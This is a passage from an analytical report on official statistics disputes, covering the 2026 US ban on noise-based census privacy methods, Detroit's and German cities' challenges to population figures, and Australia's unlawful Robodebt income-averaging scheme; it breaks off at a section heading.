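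If the consultation was too narrow, a better one might have earned more trust. If people were reacting to learning how uncertain the figures had always been, the Bureau would have lost some trust at first even with an excellent consultation. The anger began with the 2018 notice, before there was any demonstration data to misunderstand, which favours the second explanation. But that explanation does not cover the tribal complaints, which were about a specific refusal and sessions that people could not follow. Those would have been good grounds for distrust even among people who had known about swapping for years.

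A wider consultation also could not have resolved the conflict over whether to use differential privacy, even with better communication. Many users wanted the Bureau to drop it altogether, but the Bureau believed that the law required something like it. Resolving this would have required Congress to change the law or someone above the Bureau to overrule its interpretation.

### The order of June 2026

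The Department of Commerce issued Department Administrative Order 216-26 on 4 June 2026, and it took effect the same day. It covers the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that calculates GDP. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) makes accurate and objective information a "primary objective" and tells agencies to prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail by rounding, grouping or using ranges. Agencies may use suppression, which means withholding figures, only as a last resort, where the law rules out coarsening or where coarsening would ruin the statistic. They must not use "noise infusion" for any statistical product.

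For a block with seven residents, a coarsened table might give "5 to 9", a suppressed table would leave the count blank, and a noisy table might give a single wrong number, such as 9.

The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to entries in a dataset. The Bureau decided that the ban also covers swapping, which does not obviously fit that definition because it moves real records and adds no numbers to them. Nick Hart, who runs the non-partisan Data Foundation, heard officials explain the decision at a statistics conference in Boston in August. He reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) that they reasoned that swapping changes the values in protected records and that researchers have long classed it as noise. The Bureau therefore cannot return to swapping, which it used from 1990 to 2010.

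The ban also covers synthetic data, meaning artificial records that a statistical model generates to resemble real ones, when the Bureau uses them as the final protection for a product. The Bureau may still use them for imputation, such as inferring how many people live at 107 Elm Street. It could not hide an unusual family on that street by swapping its record with one from another block.

The order has several exceptions. It does not affect tables the Census Bureau has already published, and staff can keep using internal files that already contain noise if they add no more. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* also exempts working papers, journal articles and conference talks in which employees state that the views are their own. One set of job statistics relies on unemployment-insurance records that states supply voluntarily. About a dozen of the state agreements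 require noise, so the Bureau will keep adding it until those agreements are renegotiated.

The department did not invite public comment before issuing the order. Georgetown CCF, a university centre on children's health policy, says in *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) that the order is, as far as it knows, unprecedented in overriding the agencies' technical judgement in this way. North Carolina's state budget office (NC OSBM, 2026) points out that the published order gave no reason for the change and left most details for later. In a joint statement published by the Population Association of America (PAA, 2026), five organisations of researchers and data users warned that the result would be less privacy, less usable data, or both.

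### Whether the ban makes the census more accurate

The Bureau defends the order by citing accuracy and trust, and acknowledges that noise led people to see its statistics as less accurate and less trustworthy. George Cook, its acting director, said in Boston that the Bureau would now "disseminate more or less what it's collected". Officials also argued that users can see and allow for coarsening and suppression more easily than noise.

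This serious argument answers the complaint of users who felt deceived. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026) explains that a coarsened figure is true but less detailed. Anyone who reads "5 to 9" knows the true count lies in that range, while a 9 in a 2020 block table comes with no such limits.

But the Bureau still has to prevent anyone from working out individual answers, and without noise it can do so only by publishing less. The privacy researcher Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that taking away useful tools does not remove the trade-off between privacy and detail. The Data Foundation, which takes no position on the order, agrees that the Bureau would have to combine areas, publish fewer figures or drop tables.

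Suppressing one figure often requires suppressing others. Suppose a table divides a block's 20 residents into groups of 9, 6, 4 and 1, and the Bureau withholds the 1. A reader can recover it by subtracting the other three figures from 20. The Bureau therefore has to withhold another figure, perhaps for a group large enough to publish safely. After the 1970 and 1980 censuses, such losses left users so dissatisfied that the Bureau looked for alternatives. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, expect the order to push the Bureau back towards the standards of 1980.

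Rounding can also produce larger errors than noise. Suppose 100 blocks have two residents each, and the Bureau rounds every block to the nearest five. Each block becomes 0, so the total is 0 instead of 200. If the Bureau instead added independent noise of about three people to each block and kept any negative figures, the total would typically be off by about 30. The Bureau could publish an accurate total for the 100 blocks separately, but it couldn't do so for every combination of blocks a mapmaker might put in a district, because an attacker could subtract one total from another to work out a single block's count.

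A variant called probabilistic rounding avoids most of this problem. The computer rounds a block of 2 up to 5 40 per cent of the time and down to 0 otherwise, so the average is still 2. Over 100 such blocks, the total would typically be off by about 25. This random error is about as large as the noise, yet Hart reports that the Bureau classes the method as coarsening. The Bureau may use it for other products if an internal committee approves each one, but not for the 2030 census. The ban was meant to improve accuracy, but it leaves the census with ordinary rounding, which can be much less accurate for anyone combining small areas.

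Removing the noise will hardly improve county totals, because the noise there was already tiny compared with ordinary counting errors. It could make figures for single blocks noticeably more accurate, but those are the figures the Bureau is most likely to merge or withhold.

APDU, the Association of Public Data Users, gives the example of Kansas, where 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 people and even county tables may be hard to publish. Schools that plan using the number of children of each age may get only five- or ten-year age groups. Researchers could apply to see more detail in secure government facilities, but few rural councils have the staff for that. APDU also expects the order to restrict what the Bureau can publish about errors in the 2030 census, such as how many young children it missed in each county. If so, errors would be harder to detect, although the policy was adopted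 for the sake of accuracy.

At a session in Boston, officials said that the order would not end any statistical product. But Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that they also conceded that the Bureau would be unable to publish some data. Both statements can be true, since a product can continue with fewer tables or larger geographic areas.

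### The American Community Survey and the 2030 census

The order first disrupted the American Community Survey, which continuously collects data from households on income, schooling, commuting and some 40 other subjects. The Bureau had released the previous year's results on 11 September 2025. On 4 August 2026 it announced a delay to the next set without giving a new date. A month later, the Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, wrote to the Secretary of Commerce, blamed the order and asked for a solution.

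The delay was about seven weeks. The Census Bureau (2026) scheduled the release for 29 October. The main tables cover places of at least 65,000 people, and a simpler set covers places of at least 20,000. Figures for smaller places depend on a separate product that combines five years of answers. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to publish the next five-year set in January 2027.

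These releases will not show the full effect of the ban because the Bureau is phasing in the new methods. It expects its first fully compliant five-year file in 2029, so users in small towns may not know for some time what they have lost.

For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to publish new demonstration data in mid-2027 and make its decisions in 2028, after public feedback. Users will again be able to compare trial tables with ones they know, but the department has already ruled out noise and swapping. APDU notes that officials have also cited the order as a reason to drop some demographic questions, and the Bureau's September proposal includes this change.

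Users also have fewer ways to be heard than they did before 2020. An online forum for users of the American Community Survey, with more than 7,000 members, was due to close in September 2025 because the Census Bureau could not renew its contract. When Hart asked in Boston how people could give meaningful feedback on the order, officials welcomed comments and promised to attend similar events but did not offer a permanent channel.

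### Who should settle the trade-off

In Boston, Michael Hawes of the Census Bureau said that how to balance privacy and accuracy was a policy decision, "not a technical one". The inventors of differential privacy had taken the same view in 2006, describing epsilon as a number "chosen by policy". Hart complained that Bureau staff had nevertheless long presented the choice of epsilon as a technical matter. Statisticians can calculate how much accuracy a town would lose for a given gain in privacy, but they cannot determine from their training whether the town should accept that loss.

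The Data Foundation therefore wants accountable officials to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it, and statisticians to find the method that meets that standard with the least damage to the data. It thinks the order can be read as a legitimate policy decision about how far published figures may depart from the real ones, although it admits that the line between policy and method is unclear. APDU accepts that officials may put accuracy first but argues that banning particular methods does not follow from that.

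APDU has the better argument. The order does not set a minimum level of accuracy or a maximum level of risk. Bureau leaders say their duty to protect answers has not changed, so if noise is forbidden, the public must give up detail. The department published no estimate of how much detail would be lost or who would lose it. It also ruled out noise even where noise would give more accurate figures for the same protection. Under the Data Foundation's own division, that kind of question would go to statisticians.

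Leaving everything to the Bureau is not a good answer either. Its experts ran a far more open process than the department did, but they made the most important choice before they asked for comments. The Secretary of Commerce, who is appointed by an elected president, has a stronger claim to make that choice. But the Secretary belongs to an administration with an interest in how districts are drawn and money is shared out, so there should be some check on how the Secretary makes it.

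To bind both sides, officials could first publish the largest error they would accept for places of different sizes and the highest success rate they would tolerate for an attacker. The Bureau would then test noise, swapping, rounding and suppression against those limits, using the original 2010 responses, and publish the results for comment. Officials could still reject the method that performed best, but they would have to explain why. Much of this is feasible, because the Bureau set itself an accuracy target for redistricting data before 2020 and ran a simulated attack on several of the methods.

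Congress has already asked for something similar. A law on the use of evidence in government requires the White House budget office to issue a rule setting standards for judging how sensitive each data product is, with public risk assessments to support any decision to release it. The office had not issued the rule by July 2026.

Such a procedure would need firmer legal backing than a departmental order, which the next Secretary can replace. A formal regulation would be harder to reverse, since officials normally have to invite comments before changing one, and a law would be harder still. In the meantime, the exemption for staff research means Bureau employees could apply noise and the permitted methods to the same 2010 responses and publish the comparison as a working paper alongside the 2027 demonstration data.

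## Cities that disputed their population: Detroit and Germany

Most cities care more about their own population figure than about census methods. A US city that thinks its figure is too low can ask the Census Bureau to review the underlying data, and can sue if that fails. A German city can challenge its official population in court because the figure is a formal decision by a statistical office. Detroit eventually got a higher figure without a court order. Berlin and Hamburg lost their case, which also raised the question of whether officials should delete census records that a city might need as evidence.

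### What the Census Bureau will correct

After the 2020 census, state, local and tribal governments could dispute their counts through two programmes. The older one, Count Question Resolution, dates from 1990 and covers mistakes in handling information that the Census Bureau already has. A town can object that the Bureau's map puts its boundary in the wrong place, that a block of flats was counted in the neighbouring town, or that an address and its residents were lost during processing. It cannot submit evidence of people whom the census takers missed. The town can therefore have a family restored to the count if a processing error deleted them, but not if a census taker wrongly recorded their house as empty.

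Governments filed 123 of these cases, according to GAO's *2020 Census* (2024). The Bureau accepted 104 for review, and 60 of them led to a new housing or population count. Another 29 corrected the recorded locations of homes without changing any population count, and 15 changed nothing. After the 2010 census, governments filed 239 cases, which added only 527 people to the national count.

A town can use its corrected count to apply for funding that depends on official census figures. But the corrections do not affect seats in the House or the data used to draw districts, and the Census Bureau (2024) did not redo its published tables.

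The other programme, the Post-Census Group Quarters Review, was a one-off for group quarters whose count the pandemic had disrupted. This time the Bureau accepted new information. Governments filed 74 cases covering about 4,000 facilities, roughly two-thirds of them student housing, and the Bureau approved 54 cases at least in part. It added the results to its yearly population estimates but did not change the 2020 count, because officials believed the law barred them from adding new data to a published census.

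Privacy rules made this review hard to use. A city could not look up how many people the Bureau had counted in each dormitory, so it had to guess which facilities to dispute. If the city won, the Bureau would not tell it which of those facilities had been miscounted.

The Census Bureau's *2020 Census Operational Assessment Report* judged Count Question Resolution a success because it let governments ask for a review. A programme could meet that standard without correcting any errors. The 60 revised counts are better evidence that the programme works, but only for the narrow kind of mistake it covers.

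### Why demolishing an empty house cost Detroit two people

Detroit gained about 1,400 people from the group quarters review, but the Bureau refused to change the rest of the city's 2020 count, as Klinefelter (2023) reported for local radio. The census had found about 639,000 residents, 31,000 fewer than the Bureau's own estimate for 2019. The University of Michigan's *Analysis of the Census 2020 Count in Detroit* called such a fall in one year "anomalous and implausible" and compared the count in ten small areas with postal records. Ren Farley, one of its authors, thought the Bureau had sent too few census takers and that some had marked occupied but run-down homes as vacant, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit’s census lawsuit could have big ramifications for the city* (2024). Count Question Resolution does not cover such mistakes.

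The city's main dispute was over what happened next. Between censuses, the Bureau estimates each city's population every year from its housing:

household population = housing units × share occupied × average household size

In Detroit this came to just over two people per housing unit, so the Bureau added about two residents for each new home and subtracted about two for each demolished one, whether or not anyone had lived there.

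Suppose a street has ten houses, and 20 people live in eight of them, for an average of two people per house across all ten. If the city demolishes one of the two empty houses, the estimate falls to 18, although nobody has moved. If a builder then repairs the other empty house and a family of three moves in, the street has 23 residents, but the estimate stays at 18 because the Bureau has seen no new construction.

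The Census Bureau subtracted over 8,000 residents from its estimate of Detroit's population because the city demolished more than 4,000 homes in 2021 and 2022. Mayor Mike Duggan told the Bureau that people had also repaired and moved into more than 6,000 abandoned homes in those years, and that the Bureau had not counted any of them.

The Bureau had assumed that its 2020 count already included the repaired houses. Kurt Metzger, a demographer who used to work for the Bureau in Detroit, disagrees. He told Klinefelter (2026), in an interview for *Data expert argues U.S. Census Bureau must change its methods for Detroit*, that many of these houses lacked windows or had damaged roofs in 2020, so they did not qualify as housing units. He also thinks the Bureau had not counted many of the houses that the city later demolished, which would mean that it was subtracting homes it had never included.

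Another rule, the county cap, lowered the estimate again. The Bureau estimates a county's population from births, deaths and migration, then scales the estimates for its cities and towns so that they add up to the county figure. If the cities and towns add up to 1,800,000 people but the county estimate is 1,750,000, the Bureau multiplies each city's figure by 1,750,000/1,800,000, or about 0.972, so a city of 650,000 drops to about 632,000. If that city then proves it has 1,000 more residents, its figure rises by only about 620, and the county's other cities and towns lose about 620 between them.

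Detroit blamed the cap for the loss of more than 20,000 residents over 2021 and 2022. The city estimated its total undercount at more than 38,000.

### A challenge with no open window

The Bureau's Population Estimates Challenge Program lets local governments dispute these yearly estimates. A city can submit evidence about its housing, such as building permits, demolitions, conversions and construction without a permit, according to GAO's *Population Estimates* (2024). The Census Bureau (2023) accepts a challenge only if the evidence shows that its data, processes or calculations were incorrect. Only counties can challenge the births, deaths and migration figures behind a county's estimate, so a city like Detroit cannot use the programme to contest the county estimate that caps its own.

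The Bureau suspended the programme in January 2020 because of the census. In May 2022 it published an estimate that Detroit had lost 7,150 residents in a year. Duggan called the estimate "divorced from reality", according to Axios' *Detroit sues Census Bureau over population estimates "divorced from reality"* (2022). In August he asked for the components of the estimate, the first step in a challenge. The Bureau refused the same day because the programme was still suspended, and Detroit sued in September.

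The Bureau reopened the programme on 22 November 2022 but would not accept challenges to the estimates it had published in May. Its regulations gave governments 90 days from publication to file a challenge, and that period had ended by the end of August. The programme had been closed throughout that period, so no city could have filed in time. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan nevertheless declined to order an immediate review in *City of Detroit v. United States Department of Commerce* (2023). It found that the Bureau had no clear duty to provide one because the regulations left late challenges to the Bureau's discretion.

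The Bureau did let cities dispute their 2021 figures a year later, as part of its next set of estimates. It received 12 challenges to that set, in a country with more than 78,000 cities, towns and similar areas. Two counties sent incomplete evidence, two local governments withdrew, and the Bureau rejected one challenge. It accepted the remaining seven and revised each estimate in the direction the local government expected. Two of the seven governments had asked for a lower figure, including Berlin, Massachusetts, whose estimate fell by almost 20 per cent.

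Detroit's challenge added 2,470 people to its population estimate for 2021 and 5,185 to the one for 2022, according to ArcaMax's *Detroit sues Census Bureau again, accuses feds of undercounting*. The city had wanted far more, and in March 2024 it sued again, this time over the Census Bureau's method. It wanted the Bureau to use evidence such as new utility accounts, postal records and the city's inspections of repaired houses.

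### How a new method raised the estimate

The Bureau changed its method while the second lawsuit was under way. By the time it published its 2023 estimate in May 2024, it had accepted that most of the demolished homes were abandoned, as Bridge Michigan reported. It also began to give cities credit for homes that owners had brought back into use. Its 2025 release revised the earlier years:

| Detroit's population in July | As first published | In the 2025 release |
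|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 620,376 | 634,702 |
| 2023 | 633,218 | 638,914 |
| 2024 | 645,705 | 645,705 |

BridgeDetroit's *New data confirms Detroit is a growing city* reports that the city grew by 4,212 people between 2022 and 2023, which implies a revised 2022 figure 14,326 higher than the original. That increase is nearly three times the gain from the formal challenge. Other updates to the Bureau's data may explain some of the difference, but changing the method apparently raised Detroit's estimate much more than correcting the data had.

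The revisions also make it easy to exaggerate the city's growth. The City of Detroit's *Capping off a historic turnaround, Detroit now leads Michigan in population growth* (2025) reported a gain of 12,487 residents since the previous year's report. The city added 6,791 of these during the year, and the other 5,696 came from correcting the 2023 estimate.

The City of Detroit's *New Census data shows Detroit continues population growth as housing investment rises* (2026) credits the city's challenge for the new method. That is plausible, since the Bureau accepted much of Detroit's argument. But a House committee had already told the Bureau in 2022 to consider more flexible methods, and in March 2024 the Bureau received money for 17 new staff to improve its estimates. The lawsuits may have added pressure, although *Detroit Needs More Evidence In Census Row, Judge Says* (Ferguson, 2024) reports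 that in December 2024 a judge was still asking Detroit for more evidence that it had been undercounted and had lost funding.

The loss of funding was hard to prove. Detroit thought a higher population figure could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in federal and state money, while Metzger and Farley estimated $4 million to $10 million a year in direct federal funding.

The county cap remains in place. Detroit says the cap still lowers its population estimate by almost 30,000 residents, but by mid-June 2026 a federal judge had ruled that it was "neither arbitrary and capricious nor intentionally discriminatory". Metzger agrees that the Bureau does not mean to discriminate, but he argues that the cap hurts poorer places because the Bureau uses tax records to estimate migration between counties, which he thinks undercounts poor counties. His concern is reasonable, since people who file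 no tax return are missing from those records. In 2024 the Bureau began studying whether the housing method would also work for counties. Using it for both cities and counties would remove most of the mismatch that makes the cap necessary.

### Why Berlin and Hamburg went to court

Before 2011, Germany had last held a census in 1987 in the west and 1981 in the east, according to the government's bill for the new census, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Anordnung des Zensus 2011* (Bundesregierung, 2009). Until the new count, officials updated the old totals with births, deaths and moves, so errors built up for decades.

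Germany's 2011 census started from population registers, the local lists where residents must record their address. These lists include people who have left without telling the authorities and omit people who have arrived without registering. In municipalities with at least 10,000 residents, interviewers visited a sample of addresses to estimate both errors.

Suppose a city has 50,000 people on its register, 5,000 of them at the sampled addresses. The interviewers find 4,700 of those 5,000, along with 100 people who are not on the register. The sampled addresses therefore have 4,800 residents, or 96 per cent of the registered number, and the city's official population becomes 48,000. In smaller municipalities, officials questioned residents where their sources disagreed and corrected those entries individually, rather than extrapolating from a sample.

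The new figures were about 180,000 below the running total in Berlin and about 83,000 below it in Hamburg. Both cities are also federal states, and the lower figures cost them millions in funding, according to DW's *Berlin, Hamburg lose court battle over census* (2018). They asked the Federal Constitutional Court to review the census law, arguing that the census methods were unfair. Other cities contested their figures in the administrative courts. In one case, the administrative court in Bremen (Verwaltungsgericht Bremen, 2014) dismissed the city's claim but allowed an appeal.

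The Constitutional Court upheld the census on 19 September 2018 (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2018). The court accepted that the federal government must treat states and municipalities equally when it determines their populations. But it held that the legislature had some freedom to choose a method, because it had to predict how well each one would work. The legislature could use different methods in large and small municipalities if it had good reasons and could expect both to produce sufficiently accurate figures. A trial in 2001 had suggested that registers were less reliable in big cities, which gave the legislature a reason to use the sample there.

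This resembles the US Supreme Court's reasoning in 1996, when it let the Secretary of Commerce refuse to adjust the 1990 census. In both countries, showing that a city's figure is probably wrong does not prove that the government acted unlawfully. German cities can at least rely on a principle of equal treatment, but that is of limited use if the court accepts a reasonable prediction of accuracy in place of accurate results.

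### Deleting the evidence

To check its figure, a city like the one with 50,000 registered residents would want to know which 300 people the interviewers failed to find. Some might have moved away years ago, while others might have been on holiday or not answered the door. The city would need names and addresses to find out, but the census law required officials to delete them. *Zensus 2011*, an article by the German civil liberties group Humanistische Union, explains that officials gave every person, household and home an identifying number and could store it with the answers for up to four years.

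Germany had strong reasons for this rule. In a 1983 case about an earlier census, the Constitutional Court recognised a right to "informational self-determination", meaning that people should generally control the use of their personal data. The government can more easily justify collecting so much information for statistics if it removes the identifying details once it no longer needs them.

In August 2015, while the Berlin case was pending, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2015) suspended the deletion rule for up to six months. It weighed the harm from keeping the records too long against the harm from deleting them too soon. Officials could delete the records later, but they could not restore them if the court found the census unlawful. The court extended the suspension in further orders between February 2016 and May 2018, so it lasted about three years.

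The 2018 judgment ended the suspension and upheld the census law "ohne Abstriche" (without any reservations), as Gößl writes in *Der Zensus vor dem Bundesverfassungsgericht*. The deletion rule was therefore valid too. The court had protected the records while it considered the law, but it did not give cities a permanent right to have them kept.

The court took a similar view of temporary storage a few months later, when opponents of the next census asked it on privacy grounds to stop officials from transferring register data for a trial run. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2019) refused, holding that storing data is rarely harmful enough on its own to justify suspending a law. It also took into account the legal limits on how officials could use the data and the rules on secrecy and security.

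The U.S. Census Bureau keeps individual census records, whereas in Germany they may be gone before a court can examine them. The American records become public after 72 years, but until then the bureau does not show them even to a city that disputes its count.

Neither arrangement is necessary to protect privacy. A statistical office could delete the identifying details for every municipality that hasn't objected by a short deadline, and keep the rest under seal until the disputes end. A court-appointed expert could then revisit or recheck a sample of the contested addresses without giving the city any names. The office would still keep some people's data longer because their city had sued, but this would affect far fewer people than the court's nationwide halt to deletion did.

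### The disputes over the 2022 census

For its next census, in 2022, Germany extended sampling to municipalities with fewer than 10,000 residents. *Die Einwohnerzahlermittlung für verbandsangehörige Gemeinden im Zensus 2022*, by Peters and Lorentz, describes how officials estimated populations in states with many tiny municipalities, where the sample contained few addresses. The change answers part of the earlier complaint about unequal methods, but it also multiplies interviewers' mistakes in small municipalities. If interviewers sample 100 of a village's 1,000 registered residents and wrongly conclude that a family of four has left, the official population falls by 40.

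Many municipalities again received lower figures than they expected. The university city of Gießen has filed a formal objection, usually the step before a lawsuit. It had 94,508 people on its register and expected the lower census figure to cost it about €9 million a year from 2026, according to the local outlet Gießen aktuell. Its mayor, Frank-Tilo Becher, could not understand why the register should be less accurate than an estimate from a sample. The usual answer is that the register might be too high because people forget to deregister, which is especially likely in a city with many students. But this doesn't show whether the sample measured the error correctly.

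Landkreis Ludwigsburg, a district near Stuttgart, has also demanded a correction. It attributes its fall in population to about 800 unresolved cases and wants officials to use registration records, waste-collection bills and voter rolls to settle on a reliable figure. The waste bills could be useful independent evidence, but the voter rolls are less useful because German authorities compile them from the registers whose accuracy is in dispute.

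After the 2018 judgment, municipalities will find it hard to argue that sampling is unlawful in itself. They have a better chance if they can show that officials applied the method badly, for example by mishandling duplicate registrations, or that the results in small places were much less precise than lawmakers intended. They will again need detailed records to show either.

In *Registerzensus als Fundament für eine moderne Statistiklandschaft* (2026), the Deutscher Städtetag, the association of German cities, calls for a 2031 census based on registers instead of another such survey, with no local survey offices. It says the 2022 survey was expensive, late and of limited use for small areas. A register-based census would spare cities the disputes over samples, but officials would need another way to find people who had moved away without telling anyone.

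## Robodebt: averaged income used to claim debts in Australia

The people the Australian government pursued under a scheme nicknamed Robodebt mostly had to argue alone, unlike a city that disputes its population. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services used software to look for possible social security overpayments, estimating people's earnings by income averaging, and then claimed the money back. The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging alone, according to the Federal Court judge Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

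### How averaging created a debt

People on Australian benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the more they earned, the less benefit they received. The department also had tax records of their pay for the whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the scheme's software divided the year's pay by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference. Anyone who could not show that they had reported correctly received a demand to repay part of the benefit.

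Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, loses her job, and spends the second half on benefits, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Averaging spreads this evenly, at A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which she had no work, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000.

Under a simplified benefit that pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, someone earning A$1,000 a fortnight would be entitled to only A$200. The department would therefore conclude that it had overpaid the woman by A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, and would claim A$5,200 from her even though she owes nothing.

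Her total income for the year is correct, but the average is A$1,000 too high in 13 fortnights and A$1,000 too low in the other 13. These errors would cancel in a census total, but they do not here because the department looked only at the fortnights in which she received a benefit.

Averaging can also go wrong for someone who is on benefit all year. A casual worker who earns A$2,000 one fortnight and nothing the next is entitled to A$0 and then A$600, because a benefit cannot fall below zero. Averaging treats the worker as earning A$1,000 each fortnight, which reduces the total entitlement to A$400 (A$200 each fortnight) and creates a false debt of A$200 every four weeks.

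The average would be exactly right for someone who earned a steady A$1,000 a fortnight and reported none of it. A gap between the two sets of figures was therefore a good reason to make enquiries, but the department could not tell from the gap whether it was dealing with this person or with the woman who had lost her job.

### A guess that the recipient had to disprove

Income averaging is a poor form of imputation. When the US Census Bureau fills in a household's missing data, it tries to copy only from similar households. Averaging instead estimates someone's income in the fortnights they were on benefit partly from the fortnights they were at work, which are the least likely to be similar.

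The Bureau also imputes only as a last resort, whereas Robodebt started with the average, and the department used a person's real fortnightly earnings only if that person supplied them. According to the Law Society Journal, officials seldom averaged incomes before 2015, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement. Robodebt would not have met the conditions in *Utah v. Evans*, which accepted imputation for a tiny share of people after the Bureau had made every effort to reach them.

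Unlike the family at 107 Elm Street, which never has to disprove the Bureau's guess about its size, Robodebt recipients had to find payslips or bank statements to disprove their debts. These records were sometimes years old because the scheme reached back to 2010–11. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the letters did not explain how the debt had arisen, so many recipients had little idea what they were trying to disprove.

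This reversed the burden of proof. Under the Social Security Act, a debt exists "if, and only if" the person was not entitled to the payment, as lawyers from Victoria Legal Aid argued in court. The department therefore needed evidence of what the person had earned in the relevant fortnights. It sometimes added a 10 per cent penalty, which required a further finding that the person had failed to report a change in income. Officials seem to have assumed that an averaged debt also proved this failure. The later public inquiry called that "an extraordinary assumption", in a passage that Self-Employed Australia reproduces.

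The Australian government recovered supposed debts from people's later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, whereas a wrong guess about 107 Elm costs the family nothing directly. In 2017 the government took A$11,500 overnight from Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne who had already agreed to a payment plan. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that she could not then afford medical care for her daughter. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

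The government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

### Legal advice that Cabinet never saw

Human Services designed and ran the scheme, but another department, Social Services, was responsible for the law and policy on benefits. In November 2014, Social Services' lawyers advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation", because the Act required officials to consider what a person had actually earned each fortnight.

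In February 2015 officials sent a summary of the plan to Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, and warned him that it would need a change in the law. Morrison agreed that they should develop it further. By 3 March they had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that did not mention averaging. In it they stated that the law did not have to change and that the method of assessing income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

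Opponents of sampling in the 2000 US census could study the plan in advance, but even the Australian ministers who approved Robodebt could not have told from the proposal how it would work.

By the end of 2016, critics were publicly questioning whether the scheme was accurate or legal. The department paused it in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry. According to findings that the National Anti-Corruption Commission quotes, Social Services gave the Ombudsman its 2014 legal advice but falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the plan, so the lawyers' objection no longer applied. Social Services withheld the instructions the lawyers had received in 2014, which would have shown that they were advising on essentially the same scheme.

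The Ombudsman was independent but relied on the departments under investigation to explain the law, and its April 2017 report left out the doubts about legality. Human Services resumed the scheme. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports that the public inquiry later found the omission gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" and criticised the acting Ombudsman for not seeking outside legal advice.

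### Why winning an appeal changed so little

Anyone who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could overturn the department's decision, and those who did often won. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal's first tier made 431 decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging and about 114 that did not. These figures come from the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a 2024 speech by Justice Kyrou.

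The department cancelled or recalculated the debt of the person who had won but kept using averaging on everyone else. In 2017 the tribunal member Terry Carney found that the government could not legally enforce debts of this kind. Human Services did not appeal. The inquiry found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

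Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, told the inquiry that she had never read a key ruling against the scheme (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). She agreed that the department should have appealed against such decisions if it disagreed with them. One of her colleagues had warned in an email at the time that letting a "zero-debt" decision stand would "open up Pandora's box" (The New Daily, *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt*, 2023).

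The department's losses at the tribunal's first tier did not end income averaging, because hardly anyone knew about them. The tribunal usually published only the rulings of its second tier, which heard appeals from the first. When the department accepted a loss, it gave up one debt of a few thousand dollars but avoided the risk of a public ruling against the whole method. Whatever its officials intended, the department could keep using the method by not appealing.

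Appeals were also rare, with the 431 decisions amounting to about one for every thousand people affected. People who found their old payslips could get a debt cancelled more easily, but only by showing that the average was wrong in their own case. The department had no right to demand this proof, and it went on demanding it from others.

The judge who approved the first Robodebt settlement in 2021 thought the government could have avoided the harm by acting on the tribunal's decisions or appealing them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* now quotes this remark to other agencies.

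### The case that ended averaging

Deanna Amato, a local government employee, learned of her debt in January 2019, when the government took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, said she owed A$2,754 for a student allowance she had received in 2012. It had sent its letters to her old address, as Pro Bono Australia reports, and had added a penalty when she did not reply.

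Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took her case to the Federal Court, asking it to decide whether the government could lawfully replace her reported income with an average, according to the service's *Explainer* (2019). A ruling would affect every other averaged debt. About a week before the hearing, the government conceded that the debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund were all unlawful. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reports that the court's order of 27 November 2019 recorded that there had been no "probative material", or real evidence, to support the debt.

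The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, had already advised it in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. On 19 November an internal Centrelink email told staff to stop claiming debts on the basis of averages. The same day, other recipients filed a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of everyone in their position. The government later cancelled debts that relied on averaging and refunded what people had paid.

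The effect of the lawsuit is hard to separate from that of the Solicitor-General's advice. But government lawyers had raised the same objection five years earlier, and tribunal members had repeated it many times since. Amato's case was different because a judge was about to decide the question in open court, and the government could not end the case by cancelling her debt and staying silent about the method. Few people would pay for a Federal Court action over A$2,754, but Amato had lawyers who had chosen her case as a test.

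### What became of the officials

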